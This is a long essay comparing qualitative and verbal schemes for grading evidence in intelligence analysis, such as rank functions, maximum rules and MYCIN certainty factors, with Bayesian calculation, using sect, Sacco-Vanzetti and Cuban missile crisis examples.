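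When two paths have opposite signs, the result is a question mark. A report that a member of Hakka has a chemistry degree is a plus for the sect's expertise, and a report that its chemists failed at simpler work is a minus. The signs don't show which report matters more, but Co-Arg gets an answer by balancing two grades. Liu and Wellman (2013), in *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, first published in 1998, point out that a question mark also spreads to everything that depends on it. They proved that resolving a question mark can be as hard as a full numerical calculation.

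Liu and Wellman bring in numbers at one node at a time until the sign becomes clear. In tests on 10,000 random networks for each of four settings, this took on average 70 to 86 percent as many node removals as a full calculation. But someone who needs a numerical model in reserve may as well use it throughout, and Liu and Wellman suggest that this is perhaps the main reason qualitative methods have had little practical use.

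*Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (2013, originally 1999) uses no numbers but adds strong and weak signs, so that a strong plus can outweigh a weak minus. Signs can also help explain a numerical model. In *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Druzdzel and Henrion (1993) give a method for finding the effect of a piece of evidence on every node, which helps a program generate explanations.

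### Orders of magnitude

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions grade how surprising a statement would be, using whole numbers from zero to infinity. Goldszmidt and Pearl (1996), in *Qualitative probabilities for default reasoning, belief revision, and causal modeling*, treat these ranks as rough orders of magnitude. If the unit is one tenth, a probability near 1 in 10 has rank 1 and one near 1 in 100 has rank 2. They call a statement of rank 0 possible. For higher ranks, the statement's denial is believed at rank 1, strongly believed at rank 2 and very strongly believed at rank 3.

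Adding ranks replaces multiplying probabilities, and subtracting ranks replaces dividing them. Taking the lowest rank replaces adding the probabilities of several cases, because the most probable case dominates the total. Bayes' rule works because subtracting one whole number from another gives a single answer.

In the fire alarm example, if each rank is a factor of one tenth, then fire, tampering and smoke without a fire all have a rank of about 2. An alarm without fire or tampering has rank 4, and everything with a probability of a half or more has rank 0.

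| Evidence | Rank with fire | Rank without fire | Conclusion | Exact probability of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoke | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | fire and no fire both possible | 0.48 |
| alarm | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 (tampering) | fire and no fire both possible | 0.37 |
| smoke and alarm | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | fire strongly believed | 0.98 |

Ranks get all three cases right, unlike any of the 32 tables, because they drop two of the conditions that Xiang and colleagues imposed. The scale has no end, which *What I Disbelieve* (2026) says makes it harder to learn and use, and the rank of a statement doesn't determine the rank of its denial, since both can be 0.

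Ranks are also very coarse in the middle of the scale. Claims with probabilities of 30, 50 and 70 percent all have rank 0, and so do their denials. "Unlikely", "roughly even chance" and "likely" in Directive 203 would therefore merge into "possible", although many intelligence judgements depend on those distinctions. The sect with a recruited chemist, at 50 percent, would get the same description as the sect with only an informant's report of one, at 31 percent.

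Small doubts don't add up either, because the strength of belief in "A and B" is the lower of the two strengths, as in the George Mason tools. If a chain has twenty links and each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, the doubt about every link has rank 1, and so does the doubt about the whole chain. Under the scheme, the chain is believed to hold, though the probability of that is only 12 percent if the links are independent. Goldszmidt and Pearl accept this drawback as reasonable in everyday reasoning, where chains are fairly short. An intelligence report that has passed through an informant, a translator and an editor may have a longer chain.

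Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013; study from 1994), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested how much accuracy is lost when ranks replace numerical probabilities. They used a network for diagnosing a car that won't start, with nine named faults, three catch-all causes and ten possible findings, such as whether the lights work. They made 116 test cases with one to ten findings each, and ran them first with the original probabilities and then with every probability converted to a rank. In the ranked version, faults that tied for the lowest rank split the probability equally.

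With the original figures, where the average prior for a fault was 0.00036, the two versions did about equally well. The probability they gave to the true fault rose from about 0.15 with one finding to about 0.47 with all ten. The ranked version narrowed the candidates from seven faults to an average of 1.21. Henrion and colleagues then repeated the runs with higher priors. The two versions performed almost the same up to an average prior of about 0.03, but the ranked version did much worse at 0.09 and 0.21.

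The experiment covers one simple network. It also started from existing numerical estimates, so it doesn't test whether experts find ranks easier to supply. Still, it suggests that ranks should work for problems like diagnosing car faults, which are rare and can become thousands of times more probable after one good finding. An analyst whose hypotheses start at 10 or 30 percent is in the range where the ranked version failed.

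### Objections instead of grades

Darwiche and Ginsberg (2020), in *A Symbolic Generalization of Probability Theory*, which dates from 1992, asked how little structure a scheme needs to change beliefs sensibly. Their framework needs one operation to combine degrees of support for mutually exclusive statements and another to rescale them when someone accepts new evidence. Ordinary logic, numerical probability and ranks all fit the framework.

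Updating also works in a scheme where the degree of support is a sentence giving the reason for doubt. Suppose the objection to "the sect recruited a chemist" is "the informant lied", and the objection to "the sect is making gas", given the recruitment, is "the chemist makes fertiliser". The objection to both statements together is then "the informant lied or the chemist makes fertiliser". If the analyst later confirms the recruitment, the first doubt drops out and the second remains. Readers can see why the conclusion is in doubt, which a grade of "likely" doesn't show.

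The drawback is that many objections can't be compared. "The informant lied or the chemist makes fertiliser" is a worse objection than "the informant lied", because it leaves more ways to be wrong. But the scheme doesn't determine whether a lying informant is a bigger worry than a fertiliser business, so an analyst could not use it to rank two rival hypotheses with unrelated weaknesses.

Darwiche and Ginsberg checked their framework against five patterns of plausible reasoning that the mathematician George Pólya had described. Four of them hold, including the pattern that confirming a consequence of a conjecture makes the conjecture more credible. They could not tell whether the fifth, which concerns circumstantial evidence, holds. Under this pattern, if a circumstance is more credible with a conjecture than without it, proof of the circumstance can only make the conjecture more credible.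 The recruited chemist is evidence of this kind, so this pattern may be the most important of the five for intelligence work.

### Does probability have to win?

The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that any sensible scheme of this kind must be equivalent to probability. He assumed that degrees of belief are real numbers, that belief in a statement's denial depends only on belief in the statement, and that belief in "A and B" depends only on belief in A and belief in B given A. With some smoothness conditions on these functions, the beliefs can be rescaled into ordinary probabilities. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) uses this theorem to argue that when courts compare how plausible two explanations are, the grades of plausibility should obey the laws of probability.

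Cox's theorem doesn't cover the minimum rule. Dubois and Prade gave an example where belief in "A and B" is the lower of the beliefs in A and in B, and belief in "not A" is 1 minus belief in A. It meets Cox's two main assumptions but can't be rescaled into probabilities. Proofs of the theorem exclude it by adding a condition, for example that belief in "A and B" must rise whenever belief in one part rises and the other part is not impossible. Anyone who defends the minimum rule has to reject that condition. In the Hakka example, they have to accept that better evidence of expertise should not strengthen the conclusion while the funds are only "likely".

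*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, a 1999 paper (Halpern 2011), showed that the theorem can fail even with that condition when the number of possibilities is finite. The example has twelve possible outcomes in four groups of three. It starts from an ordinary probability function and shifts a tiny amount of weight, δ, between two outcomes in the last group. The resulting beliefs satisfy Cox's assumptions, and the functions that combine them are smooth.

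If beliefs are a rescaled probability, combining three links of a chain gives the same answer whichever two are combined first. In Halpern's example, combining 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 gives (3 − δ)/19 in one order and 3/19 in the other. The beliefs still satisfy the assumptions because no single chain of events among the twelve outcomes contains all three links.

Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, acknowledges that Cox had explicitly assumed the order makes no difference, and sets out several ways to repair the theorem. Most require the values to fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, either within one large domain or across many small ones. These repairs rule out a notion of belief with only finitely many gradations, such as a short list of words provides.

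Arnborg and Sjödin (2015), in *What is the plausibility of probability?*, defend the weaker condition that an analyst who has used a value once should be able to give the same value to a new, independent event elsewhere in the model. With this and their other assumptions, Cox's result holds even for models with finitely many values. The condition is hard for a short list to satisfy. If "likely" is a single value and two independent "likely" statements must together be less probable than either, then three must be less probable than two, and so on without end. The list either runs out of words or, like all the legal tables, contains a value that stays the same when multiplied by itself.

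Halpern did not conclude that people should abandon probability, and pointed out that it has many justifications besides Cox's theorem. One is the Dutch book argument, which applies to three "likely" explanations for a missing canister whether or not the theorem holds for them.

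## What happens to base rates and corroborating sources?

In the George Mason tools, the analyst supplies the final probability of the hypothesis for each item of evidence, and the program keeps the highest. This works when one item is decisive, but the result can be far from the Bayesian answer when the analyst has only several moderately good reports.

Suppose that 20 percent of sects of a certain kind have chemical weapons. Informants report weapons in 60 percent of the armed sects and, wrongly, in 20 percent of the unarmed ones, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that the informants are independent. Among armed sects, a report from one informant makes a report from another neither more nor less likely, and the same is true among unarmed sects. Counting cases in 1,000 sects gives the probabilities:

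| Reports | Armed sects with that many | Unarmed sects with that many | Probability of weapons | Co-Arg grade for that probability | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 200 | 800 | 20% | lacking support | no evidence |
| one | 120 | 160 | 43% | lacking support | lacking support |
| two | 72 | 32 | 69% | likely | lacking support |
| three | 43.2 | 6.4 | 87% | very likely | lacking support |

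Each informant reports the hypothesis itself, so the relevance is "certain" and the force of the report depends on its credibility. A single report's credibility is 43 percent, or "lacking support". The highest of several such grades is still "lacking support", however many informants there are.

The problem also occurs higher on the scale. If half of the sects were armed, one, two and three reports would raise the probability to 75, 90 and 96 percent, but the maximum rule would return "more than likely" each time. Tecuci and colleagues are right that one strong item can be enough, but that doesn't rule out several weaker items establishing a hypothesis together.

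The tools include corroboration only in the assessment of a source. One of the ten questions in TIACRITIS about a human source's truthfulness is whether other evidence confirms the report. An analyst could raise the first informant's grade because the second agrees, and the second's because the first agrees. If both grades became "likely", the maximum rule would return "likely", which is correct for two reports, but the analyst would have worked out the 69 percent without the program's help.

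### Where the base rate goes

In TIACRITIS, the analyst judges how likely the hypothesis is "based only on" the item of evidence, assuming the item is true. This judgment is a posterior probability, so an analyst who gets it right has already taken the base rate into account, but the tree shows only the resulting grade.

The correct grade for the same report from the same informant therefore depends on how common chemical weapons are:

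| Base rate | Probability after one report with a ratio of 3 | Co-Arg grade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | lacking support |
| 20% | 43% | lacking support |
| 40% | 67% | likely |
| 50% | 75% | more than likely |
| 60% | 82% | very likely |
| 90% | 96% | almost certain |

A reader who sees "very likely" can't tell whether the informant is excellent or most sects of this kind are armed anyway. The words "based only on" may also encourage the analyst to ignore what they know about sects in general. Ignoring it amounts to starting from even odds, which leads the analyst to grade the report "more than likely" to be true when the correct figure is 43 percent. A colleague who checks the tree would find a plausible grade and no sign that the base rate had been left out.

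A hidden base rate also makes grades hard to reuse. TIACRITIS can learn patterns of reasoning from expert analysts and apply them to similar hypotheses. If a pattern includes a relevance grade from a region where armed sects are common, the grade will be too high where they are rare. A likelihood ratio would be right in both regions if informants behave the same way in each.

An analyst could try to include the base rate by entering it as an argument against the hypothesis. The statement "80 percent of such sects are unarmed" makes the denial "very likely", and each report, judged from even odds, makes the hypothesis "more than likely". The balancing step then favours the denial. This is correct after one report, but a second and third report don't raise the supporting side above "more than likely", so the denial stays ahead even when the probability of weapons has reached 87 percent.

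The Admiralty Code, an older standard system for grading reports from human sources, uses a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the information. In *From Unreliable Sources*, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker interprets the letter as a likelihood and the number as a base rate, and objects that the code lists them without combining them. A NATO version gives its top credibility grade to information that other sources have confirmed, so the number represents a base rate in some cases and corroboration in others.

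Tucker blames some intelligence failures on giving prior probabilities too little weight and others on giving them too much. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts believed trusted sources about mobile weapons laboratories without asking how plausible such laboratories were in the first place. In 1973, Israeli intelligence kept to its earlier view and disregarded human sources who warned that Egypt planned to attack.

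### Pelser and Wade

The 69 and 87 percent figures depend on the informants being independent. Informants often aren't, even if they have never met, because they may be reporting the same intermediate fact.

At the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, the prosecution had to show that Sacco shot the payroll guard Berardelli. Pelser testified that he had seen Sacco at the scene from a window of the shoe factory where he worked. Wade, who was in the street about 150 feet away, would say only that he had seen a man who "looked like" Sacco. Kadane and Schum worked out a likelihood ratio for each witness, and Schum gives the formulas.

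Let H be the statement that Sacco shot Berardelli, E that Sacco was at the scene, and F that someone who looked like Sacco was there. Pelser's testimony is E* and Wade's is F*. Pelser's hit rate, h₁, is the probability that he would testify as he did if Sacco was there, and his false-positive rate, f₁, is the probability that he would do so if Sacco was not. Pelser's likelihood ratio is then:

[P(E | H) × (h₁ − f₁) + f₁] / [P(E | not-H) × (h₁ − f₁) + f₁]

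Sacco could not have shot Berardelli without being there, so P(E | H) is 1 and the numerator is h₁. The other values are matters of judgment. As an invented example, suppose Pelser's hit rate is 0.8, his false-positive rate is 0.1, and the chance that an innocent Sacco was at the scene is 0.1. The numerator is then 0.8, the denominator is 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.17, and the ratio is about 4.7.

The formula for Wade takes account of what the court has already heard from Pelser. It is easier to follow in two steps. If x is the probability that Sacco was at the scene, the probability that Wade would testify as he did is:

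W(x) = x × [P(F | E) − P(F | not-E)] × (h₂ − f₂) + P(F | not-E) × (h₂ − f₂) + f₂

Here h₂ and f₂ are Wade's hit and false-positive rates for seeing a man who looked like Sacco. Wade's likelihood ratio is W(x) with x set to the probability of Sacco's presence if Sacco is guilty, divided by W(x) with x set to the probability of Sacco's presence if Sacco is innocent. After Pelser's testimony, the second of these probabilities is:

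P(E | E*, not-H) = P(E | not-H) × h₁ / [P(E | not-H) × h₁ + P(not-E | not-H) × f₁]

If Sacco was there, so was someone who looked like him, and P(F | E) is 1. Let the chance of a lookalike in Sacco's absence be 0.2, Wade's hit rate 0.7 and his false-positive rate 0.2. Then W(x) = 0.4x + 0.3, and Wade's ratio depends on what the court knows from Pelser:

| What the court has heard | Probability that an innocent Sacco was there | Wade's likelihood ratio |
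|---|---|---|
| Wade alone | 0.10 | 0.7 / 0.34 = 2.06 |
| Pelser first | 0.08 / 0.17 = 0.47 | 0.7 / 0.488 = 1.43 |
| Pelser first, and Pelser is certainly right | 1 | 0.7 / 0.7 = 1 |

If Pelser is certainly right that Sacco was there, the court learns nothing more from Wade's testimony that someone who looked like Sacco was there. Wade's testimony has value only to the extent that Pelser may be wrong.

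The redundancy lowers the ratio of whichever witness testifies second. If Wade had testified first, his ratio would have been 2.06 and Pelser's would have fallen from 4.7 to about 3.3. Their combined ratio is about 6.7 in either order. Multiplying their separate ratios, as if the testimonies were independent, would give 9.7. With a base rate of 20 percent, the correct ratio gives a probability of 63 percent and the inflated one gives 71 percent.

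Corroboration also has a limit, because even a perfect witness could prove only that Sacco was at the scene, which is ten times as probable if he was guilty as if he was innocent. The combined ratio of any number of witnesses to his presence therefore cannot exceed 10, but multiplying the separate ratios of Pelser, Wade and a second witness like Wade would give about 20. The George Mason tools handle this limit well if the testimonies are attached to the statement "Sacco was at the scene", because the minimum rule then prevents them from raising the probability of the conclusion above the relevance of Sacco's presence to his guilt.

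The value of each witness's testimony also depends on how credible the other witness is. Pelser's colleague Constantino testified that several workers, including Pelser, dived under a workbench when the shots were fired. If Pelser saw nothing, his hit and false-positive rates are equal, his likelihood ratio is 1, and Wade's rises back to 2.06.

Under the maximum rule, the weaker of two items adds nothing. That is correct when Pelser is certainly right and nearly correct when he is very reliable. It is badly wrong for the independent informants, because their later reports are as strong evidence as the first.

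### Facts that are stronger together

Schum gives an example of the opposite effect, using the firearms evidence in the same case. The autopsy surgeon testified that the fatal bullet was the one he had marked III. The prosecution claimed that this bullet had passed through a Colt automatic (event M), said to be the one Sacco was carrying when the police arrested him. M alone is not very persuasive, because someone else might have fired the Colt. Event B is that Sacco fired that Colt during the crime. B depends on Pelser's further testimony that Sacco fired a weapon, evidence that the Colt was Sacco's, and whether the gun in court was the one the police had taken from him.

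M and B have more force together than separately, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that if Sacco is guilty, there is a 60 percent chance that he used this Colt. If he used it, M and B are both true, and if he did not, both are false. If he is innocent, suppose each has a 10 percent chance of being true and there is a 1 percent chance that both are. Each alone then has a likelihood ratio of 6. Together they have a ratio of 60, whereas it would be 36 if they were independent given his guilt. From a base rate of 20 percent, either one alone raises the probability of guilt to 60 percent, and both together raise it to 94 percent.

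*Intelligence Analysis*, by the George Mason group, calls this effect evidential synergism and illustrates it with the attacks of 11 September 2001. European sources had reported that terrorists would try to destroy the World Trade Center with airliners. The FBI had heard from flying schools that people from the Middle East were paying cash to learn to steer heavy aircraft but not to take off or land. Neither report stood out among the many that agencies receive, but together they suggested the plan.

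An analyst who notices a synergism can enter it as a single two-part argument and set the relevance of the pair as high as "certain". If the analyst enters M and B as separate arguments, the program applies the maximum rule and returns "likely".

### Agreement between unreliable sources

Tucker argues that when independent sources agree, they can generate knowledge more reliable than any of them, even if none should be trusted individually. A single source can only transmit information, and the result can't be more reliable than the source.

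In Tucker's example, an analyst wants a seven-digit number, such as a telephone number, from a source who can't remember it. The analyst asks for a guess, and the source gives seven digits but warns that they could be anything. The analyst doesn't know the number yet. But suppose a second source, who has had no contact with the first, gives the same seven digits with the same warning. The chance that two random guesses would match is one in ten million.

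Bayes' rule gives much the same result, provided the sources may once have known the number. Suppose each source has a 1 percent chance of remembering it and otherwise picks a number at random. After one source gives a number, the probability that it is right is about 1 percent. After the second source gives the same number, the probability rises to about 99.9 percent. The maximum rule would return "lacking support" both times.

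The assumption that the sources might remember the number is essential. If neither had come across it, their agreement would be an unlikely coincidence and no evidence that the number was correct. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of remembering it, agreement would raise the probability only to about 9 percent. So Tucker is right that an analyst needn't know exactly how reliable the sources are, but the analyst needs some reason to think they had access to the number.

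Agreement is such strong evidence here because the number was improbable in advance. A third source would add very little, since coincidence is already almost ruled out. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence. Two people who guess will both say "yes" a quarter of the time, and it takes seven people guessing to bring the chance that they all say "yes" below 1 percent.

Detail makes agreement between independent sources more convincing, but a detailed story from one source is less probable than a vague one, because more of it has to be true. Tucker thinks this partly explains why American and German services believed Curveball. Curveball's account of the Iraqi weapons programme was rich in detail, as corroborated stories often are, but there was no second independent witness to the mobile laboratories.

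Sources may also agree for innocent or hostile reasons. Two sources who give the same phone number may both have blurted out that of a well-known taxi company. Tucker therefore wants analysts to establish first that the reports have some common origin, then trace how the information travelled from it, and only then ask what the origin was. Most of the vaguer reports about Iraqi weapons came from the Iraqi opposition, whose members shared an interest in foreign intervention and would probably have said much the same things whether or not they were true.

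In the sect example, the second and third reports add nothing if every informant heard the story from the same person. If there is an even chance that the second informant merely repeated the first, the probability after two reports is 50 percent instead of 69.

Agreement between reports can even count against a hypothesis. Suppose that 200 of the 800 unarmed sects have an enemy who feeds stories to informants. Informants report weapons in 80 percent of those sects, in none of the other 600 unarmed sects, and in 60 percent of the armed ones. The overall rate of false reports is still 20 percent, so one report still gives a 43 percent probability that a sect is armed. But each further report lowers that probability, because informants are more likely to report weapons in a sect with an enemy than in an armed sect that hides its weapons.

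| Reports | Independent informants | All repeating one person | Some sects have an enemy spreading stories | Maximum rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | 43% | 43% | 43% | lacking support |
| two | 69% | 43% | 36% | lacking support |
| three | 87% | 43% | 30% | lacking support |

A single report has the same force in all three situations. A rule that uses only the grades of the separate reports cannot distinguish these situations, so the analyst has to provide some information about how the sources are related.

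### Grading every combination

The designers of the George Mason tools can reply that an analyst can express exactly that. In 2019 Tecuci and colleagues described an operator called the combined indicator, which uses a separate relevance grade for each combination of clues. In their example, which concerns a witness's credibility, competence, veracity and accuracy together have a relevance of "certain", competence and veracity without accuracy are only "likely", and veracity alone is "barely likely". For each combination, the program takes the lowest of the clues' own grades and the combination's relevance grade, then returns the highest result across combinations.

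For the independent informants, the analyst would grade each report alone "lacking support", each pair "likely" and all three together "very likely". If the analyst is certain that all three informants made their reports, the operator returns "very likely", as Bayes' rule does. It can also represent M and B by giving the pair a higher grade than either event alone.

The drawback is the number of judgements required. With n indicators there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to judge, because each indicator is either included or left out and the empty combination doesn't count.

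| Indicators | Grades the operator needs | Numbers for Bayes' rule with independent sources (one ratio each and a base rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 11 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the operator, because the Bayesian column assumes independence and the operator does not. A Bayesian who allowed for every possible dependence would need 15 numbers for three reports and 63 for five. An analyst with interchangeable informants can also save work by grading only "one report", "two reports" and so on. Still, the designers originally argued for words because they spare the analyst a very large number of assessments, and the operator gives up much of that advantage. Their own textbook warns that combinations multiply quickly, counting 1,013 combinations of two or more items among ten.

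Even if the analyst had time to assign all the grades, each one would depend on the base rate without stating it. If the analyst learns that only 10 percent of such sects are armed, the correct probabilities for one, two and three reports become 25, 50 and 75 percent. The analyst then has to reconsider all seven grades, whereas with Bayes' rule only the base rate needs to be changed.

The operator also can't represent agreement that counts against a hypothesis. If the analyst grades a pair lower than one of its members, the program still returns that member's higher grade. In the example of the sects with enemies, the analyst would have to enter the suspicious agreement separately, as evidence for the denial.

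### MYCIN's certainty factors

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, accumulated evidence using rules such as "if the organism is gram-positive and grows in clumps, it may be staphylococcus". Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measured how much the evidence raised (positive) or lowered (negative) belief in the hypothesis. Relevance in the George Mason tools is instead the level of belief that results from the evidence.

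When two rules supported the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them as x + y − xy. Two factors of 0.5 give 0.75, and a third gives 0.875, so support builds up without exceeding 1. MYCIN used the minimum and maximum rules only for "and" and "or" within the conditions of a rule, not to pool separate pieces of evidence for the same hypothesis.

Shortliffe and Buchanan, who devised the model, originally defined a positive certainty factor as the rise in probability divided by the largest rise possible, [P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]. This definition doesn't fit their rule for combining factors. One report about the sect raises the probability from 20 to 43 percent, a factor of about 0.29. Combining two such factors by MYCIN's formula implies a probability of 59 percent, and combining three implies 71 percent. The correct figures are 69 and 87 percent.

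Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013, originally 1986) that the order of the evidence also matters under this definition. For example, if a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4 and two items of evidence have factors of 0.7 and −0.5, the final probability is 0.41 when the favourable item comes first and 0.76 when it comes second. Horvitz and colleagues therefore class the original model as self-inconsistent.

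Heckerman kept MYCIN's combination formula but redefined the certainty factor. A favourable item with a likelihood ratio of λ has a factor of (λ − 1) / λ, so a report with a ratio of 3 has a factor of 2/3. Combining two such reports gives 8/9, which corresponds to a ratio of 9, and combining three gives 26/27, which corresponds to 27. With this definition, MYCIN's formula for favourable evidence is equivalent to multiplying likelihood ratios. From a base rate of 20 percent, two reports give a probability of 69 percent and three give 87 percent.

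Under this interpretation, Heckerman also proved that MYCIN's method requires all the evidence bearing directly on a hypothesis to be independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. MYCIN would therefore have multiplied the ratios for Pelser and Wade and overstated the case against Sacco.

The assumption is especially hard to satisfy when there are more than two possibilities. *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 2013), which also dates from 1986, gives an example with three urns. The first has equal numbers of black and white balls, the second only white ones and the third only black ones. Someone picks an urn at random and draws balls from it, putting each one back. If the first ball is black, the probability that the first urn was picked stays at one third, so a black ball seems to be no evidence for that urn. But if a white ball is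 drawn first, the third urn is ruled out, and a black ball then proves that the first urn was picked. No single certainty factor for "black" can be right in both cases.

The draws are independent for any particular urn, but "not the first urn" is a mixture of two very different urns. The unarmed sects are a similar mixture if some of them have enemies who spread stories, and a missing canister that wasn't stolen may have been misplaced or may be in use. A Bayesian can avoid this problem by calculating a probability for each rival hypothesis separately and then comparing them. The 36 and 30 percent in the example of the sects with enemies were calculated this way.

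Heckerman also found a family of combination formulas, all consistent with probability under the same assumptions, in which support builds up more and more slowly. At the limit, the formula picks the strongest single item, as the maximum rule does. This would justify the George Mason tools only if each step up their scale stood for such a large increase in the weight of evidence that a stronger item outweighed any number of weaker ones. Co-Arg's bands are too narrow for that. A hypothesis at 60 percent is "likely", and one more independent report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises it to 82 percent, two grades higher.

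Heckerman's method of questioning experts could help with the hidden base rate. Early work on MYCIN used questions such as how strongly the expert believed the hypothesis given the evidence, which don't distinguish a level of belief from a change in it. Heckerman proposed asking the expert to imagine that the hypothesis starts at 50 percent and then to say how probable the evidence makes it. If analysts graded relevance and credibility this way, "more than likely" would mean a likelihood ratio between about 2.3 and 4 for any sect, and they would enter the base rate separately, where colleagues could challenge it. But the program would then have to multiply ratios instead of choosing the highest grade, which would require a number behind each word.

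## Can analysts supply the numbers a Bayesian analysis needs?

Heckerman's way of questioning experts yields a likelihood ratio for every item of evidence, and many analysts doubt that anyone can honestly supply one. A doctor can count how many patients with a disease have a certain symptom, but there have been too few sects with chemical weapons to count how often they recruit a chemist. An analyst who says 90 percent instead of 70 has no record to support the choice. Later events won't show which number was right, because they will show only whether this one sect had the weapons.

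Heuer (1978), who ran the CIA's division for new analytical methods, describes this doubt in *Adapting Academic Methods and Models to Governmental Needs*. The agency's political analysts explained an event by the factors unique to one time and place, and distrusted the simplification that any probabilistic model requires.

A second difficulty is the number of judgements. If n statements can each be true or false, there are 2^n possible combinations. A complete description gives each combination a probability, and because the probabilities add up to 1, the last follows from the others. That leaves the analyst 2^n − 1 probabilities to judge, which is 31 for the five statements in the chain from the informant to the weapons and more than a million for twenty statements.

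A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities the analyst must supply. The analyst draws an arrow to each statement from its parents, the statements it directly depends on, and judges its probability for every combination of true and false parents. A statement with k parents therefore needs 2^k numbers. The chain needs only the nine numbers counted earlier, and twenty statements with at most two parents each need no more than 80. But a single statement with ten parents needs 1,024, and leaving out an arrow is also a judgement that one statement does not directly depend on another. Blunt, Luckie and colleagues (1967), in *The Role of Plausible Reasoning Within Military Intelligence*, a study for the US Navy, listed dependence between data as an obstacle, along with choosing the hypotheses and finding the numbers.

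An analyst who rates a relevance "very likely" has no more statistics to go on than one who writes 85 percent, so the lack of statistics is not a reason to prefer words. Words would be the better choice only if analysts couldn't produce numbers, or if using numbers made their conclusions worse. The CIA tested both possibilities in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Edwards's division of labour

The trials grew out of an idea of the psychologist Ward Edwards. *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968) proposed a system in which people estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of data and a computer combines the ratios by Bayes' rule. People never have to judge how probable the hypothesis is given all the evidence.

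Experiments at the University of Michigan prompted this division of work. *A Theorem for Prediction*, Jack Zlotnick's 1967 article in the CIA's internal journal, describes them. One box holds 60 percent red chips and 40 percent blue, and another holds the reverse. A student draws chips from one box, putting each back, and says how likely it is to be the mostly red one. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 3/2 and each blue one by 2/3, so 12 red and 8 blue give odds of about 5 to 1, and 56 red and 44 blue give about 130 to 1. The students adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but by far too little.

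A second experiment used invented intelligence reports and six hypotheses, five about different wars and one about peace. When the participants' own likelihood ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 for a war, they typically gave odds of 2 to 1, compared with about 6 to 1 when the ratios implied 19 to 1 for peace.

The chip problem has a correct answer, which the students missed. The second result is harder to interpret, because the figure of 19 to 1 depends on the participants' own ratios and on the assumption that the reports are independent. If the reports overlapped, 2 to 1 may have been closer to the truth. Multiplication also compounds small errors. Suppose the correct ratio for each of ten reports is 1.2 and the analyst assigns 1.5. Starting from even odds, the correct probability is 86 percent, but the analyst's ratios give 98 percent. The officials in Friedman's study, who were overconfident,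 might do worse if a tool multiplied their judgements.

### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence used evidence from 1962 to calculate what an analyst should have concluded about whether the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba. The starting odds for January 1962 were 10 to 1 against a shipment. The Soviet Union had never sent strategic missiles abroad, and aerial photographs had confirmed none of the more than 200 reports of missiles already on the island.

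By mid-September the odds had fallen to 3 to 1 against, which agreed with the estimate the agencies actually published that month. By the end of the first week of October the odds were even. Photographs confirmed the missiles about a week later.

The researchers gave each unit of evidence a likelihood ratio and, where the source was doubtful, a reliability rating. They gave signs of friction between Moscow and Havana a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. They gave a Cuban official's remark that Cuba would become the "buckle" in a belt of bases a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5. Zlotnick raised each ratio to the power of its reliability to allow for fabricated reports. The friction multiplies the odds on missiles by 0.86 and the remark multiplies them by 1.22, so together they barely change the odds.

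This rule for reliability is a shortcut that works only for weak evidence. Suppose the prior odds are even and a report has a 50 percent chance of being fabricated, in which case it provides no evidence either way. If a genuine report would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the rule and averaging over the two possibilities both give a probability of 55 percent. With a ratio of 1,000, averaging gives 75 percent, but the rule gives 97 percent.

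Refugees' sightings of missiles raised a different problem. An analyst who thinks missiles unlikely will rate the refugees unreliable, and that rating will then seem to confirm that missiles are unlikely. Zlotnick avoided this by not rating the refugees and instead asking how much more probable it was that such unconfirmed stories would circulate if missiles were coming. This question concerns the likelihood of the report itself, the quantity calculated as 0.64 for an armed sect and 0.16 for an unarmed one.

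The replay also showed how much can depend on the starting odds. To avoid counting the same thing twice, the researchers merged reports about one event into a single unit, and a huge collection effort shrank to a few units. Their combined effect was to multiply the odds by about 3.3 by mid-September and by 10 by early October. The probability of missiles with other starting odds would have been:

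| Odds on missiles in January 1962 | Mid-September | Early October |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 1 to 10 (used in the replay) | 25% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 53% | 77% |

Zlotnick suggested that an analyst with little evidence might report only how far it had moved the odds. He also wanted analysts to repeat the analysis with different figures to see whether the conclusion held. The replay's main weakness is hindsight, because everyone who chose the ratios in 1967 knew that the missiles had come.

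### Trials on current events

Testing on current evidence removes the hindsight, but surprise attacks, which the CIA cared most about warning of, don't happen in most weeks. Zlotnick points out in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* that researchers can't choose in advance the cases that will turn out to be surprises.

Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* describes a trial on whether the Soviet Union would attack China in September 1969. Six senior analysts from six CIA offices gave starting probabilities between 20 and 85 percent. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate and listed the events that had influenced them, including things that had not happened, such as a call-up of Soviet reservists. The organisers merged the lists. Each analyst then judged how probable it was that each event had really occurred, and how probable the event would be if an attack was coming and if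 one was not. Applying Bayes' rule to these judgements gave a second estimate.

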